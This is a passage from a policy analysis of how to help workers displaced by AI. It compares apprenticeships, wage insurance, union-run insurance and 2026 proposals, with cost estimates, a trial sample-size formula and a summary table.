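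Apprenticeships could be especially useful for young people who cannot find entry-level work. If firms think beginners cost too much for what they can do, a subsidised apprenticeship reduces that cost. It would help much less if firms no longer needed the work beginners do. An office clerk in her fifties might find an apprentice's wage too low unless the government made up part of the difference.

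Expansion also depends on employers. In 2023–24, apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training and paid on-the-job training less than 10%. Brookings reports support for funded apprenticeships in both main US parties, which may help a programme survive a change of government. Large apprenticeship programmes can be expensive. France spends about five times as much on apprenticeships as on training accounts.

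### Wage insurance and transition insurance

Retraining is a risky investment for a displaced worker a few years from retirement, and wage insurance offers help without it. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, displaced workers normally had to train to receive extended unemployment benefits. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, explains that those aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job, and the government would pay up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years.

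An office clerk who loses a $40,000 job and accepts one at $35,000 could receive up to $2,500 a year, or $5,000 in total. That is less than half the average cost of a training place.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tested the policy by comparing workers whose age made them eligible with slightly younger workers who were not, using programme applications linked to census records of workers and firms. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run, and they earned more in total over the long run. Most of the gain in earnings came from spending less time without work.

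Wage insurance could also push people into unsuitable jobs and leave them with low pay when the payments end, a concern mentioned in NBER's summary of the study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. The higher long-run earnings suggest that any such harm did not outweigh the benefit of returning to work sooner. An earlier study of workers in Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, a government could let older workers choose between them without losing much.

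The evidence for wage insurance is stronger than the evidence for top-ups or apprenticeships, but it applies most directly to people around 50 who lost their jobs to trade. A 35-year-old has longer to benefit from retraining, so the balance between retraining and wage insurance may differ. Wage insurance pays only people who find work. It would do little for a clerk in a town with no vacancies, and it might lead her into another office job that AI soon threatens.

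The cost depends heavily on who is eligible:

cost = displaced workers × share who find lower-paid work × share of the pay gap covered × average yearly pay gap × years

If 600,000 of a million displaced workers found jobs paying $5,000 less, wage insurance covering half the loss for two years would cost $3 billion. Offering all one million a training place would cost $13 billion. But if the workers were professionals whose pay fell by $25,000, uncapped wage insurance would cost $15 billion. Wage insurance also has deadweight, because some of the money would go to people who would have taken the same job anyway.

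Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) sets out a design and costs for a related policy aimed at AI disruption. The proposal is too new for any evaluation to show how workers would respond. A pilot with an age limit or a lottery would allow the same kind of test as the trade programme did.

### Current proposals

Most of the 2026 proposals call for income support alongside training, but they differ on who should run the programmes and how soon to start. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that uncertainty about the speed of AI job losses does not justify delay. This is persuasive for policies such as wage insurance, which would help displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss, but less so for courses in particular occupations, where a wrong forecast could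 waste trainees' time.

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centre-left US think tank, proposes clearer routes into growing fields and a large upgrade to unemployment insurance. These fields include health care, child and elder care, advanced manufacturing and energy, which are less exposed to language models than office work. They also include digital services, which has some of the most exposed jobs.

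Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining services, partly to help unions recruit. Unions could reach workers before a layoff and might be more trusted than a government office. However, Brookings reports that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that highly exposed workers are the least likely to belong. Unions would therefore start with few members in the offices where workers may need the most help.

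RAISE US, the organisation behind the estimate of missing white-collar jobs, has money to test ideas. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, launched it in 2026 with a $500 million fund, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. At $13,000 each, the fund would pay for about 38,000 training places, enough for 0.6% of the 6.1 million highly exposed workers with little adaptive capacity. It could do more good by testing which training works than by training people directly. RAISE US's launch partners include Anthropic and large employers such as Bank of America, so independent evaluation would matter.

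Roodman and Massenkoff recommend that funders concentrate on one leading programme, expand it quickly and measure the results. This would test whether sector programmes still work at scale, which is the largest unknown about them, but the expansion could fail as earlier copies did.

The measurement would need far more people than most past trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual standard of proof, a lottery trial needs roughly:

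people in each group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of earnings / expected gain)²

If yearly earnings have a standard deviation of $25,000, detecting a gain of $2,000 takes about 2,450 people in each group. The second Per Scholas trial, with 700 people in total, could reliably detect only gains of about $5,300 or more. A large expansion would have enough applicants for a proper lottery, which could include some who narrowly failed the entry tests. Including them would show for the first time whether strict screening turns away people who would benefit.

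The OECD's guide to learning accounts and Capus's report are more modest, since they mainly cover how to run an account that already exists or that a government has decided to create. Their advice on simple access, provider checks and co-funding could improve a scheme at any time. But following it would not give much income to a worker on a long course, and that income matters most in a fast transition.

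The table compares the changes for the three exposed groups.

| Change | Exposed professionals | Clerical and customer service workers | Young people without entry-level work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money for long courses | Helps, but rarely covers years of study | Helps most if it comes with income support | Helps if it does not depend on work history | One trial, which also included counselling |
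| Extra credit and allowance from age 40 | Helps older ones, including many who could pay | Fits older clerks well | No help | Argument |
| Extra credit by exposure and adaptive capacity | Excludes most | Helps secretaries and clerks, but misses receptionists | No help without a previous occupation | Argument |
| Employer top-ups | Reach a few, mainly in finance and insurance | Very rare in small firms | No help | Records without a comparison group |
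| Payment by results | Providers may avoid people whose old salary is hard to match | Older applicants risk rejection | Providers may favour them | Argument, with a warning from Britain |
| Apprenticeship | Usually means a large pay cut | Can suit a move into care or technical work | Good fit if firms still need beginners | Comparison of self-selected trainees |
| Wage insurance | Expensive without a cap | Good fit for people over 50 who can find work | No help without a previous wage | Comparison around an age limit |
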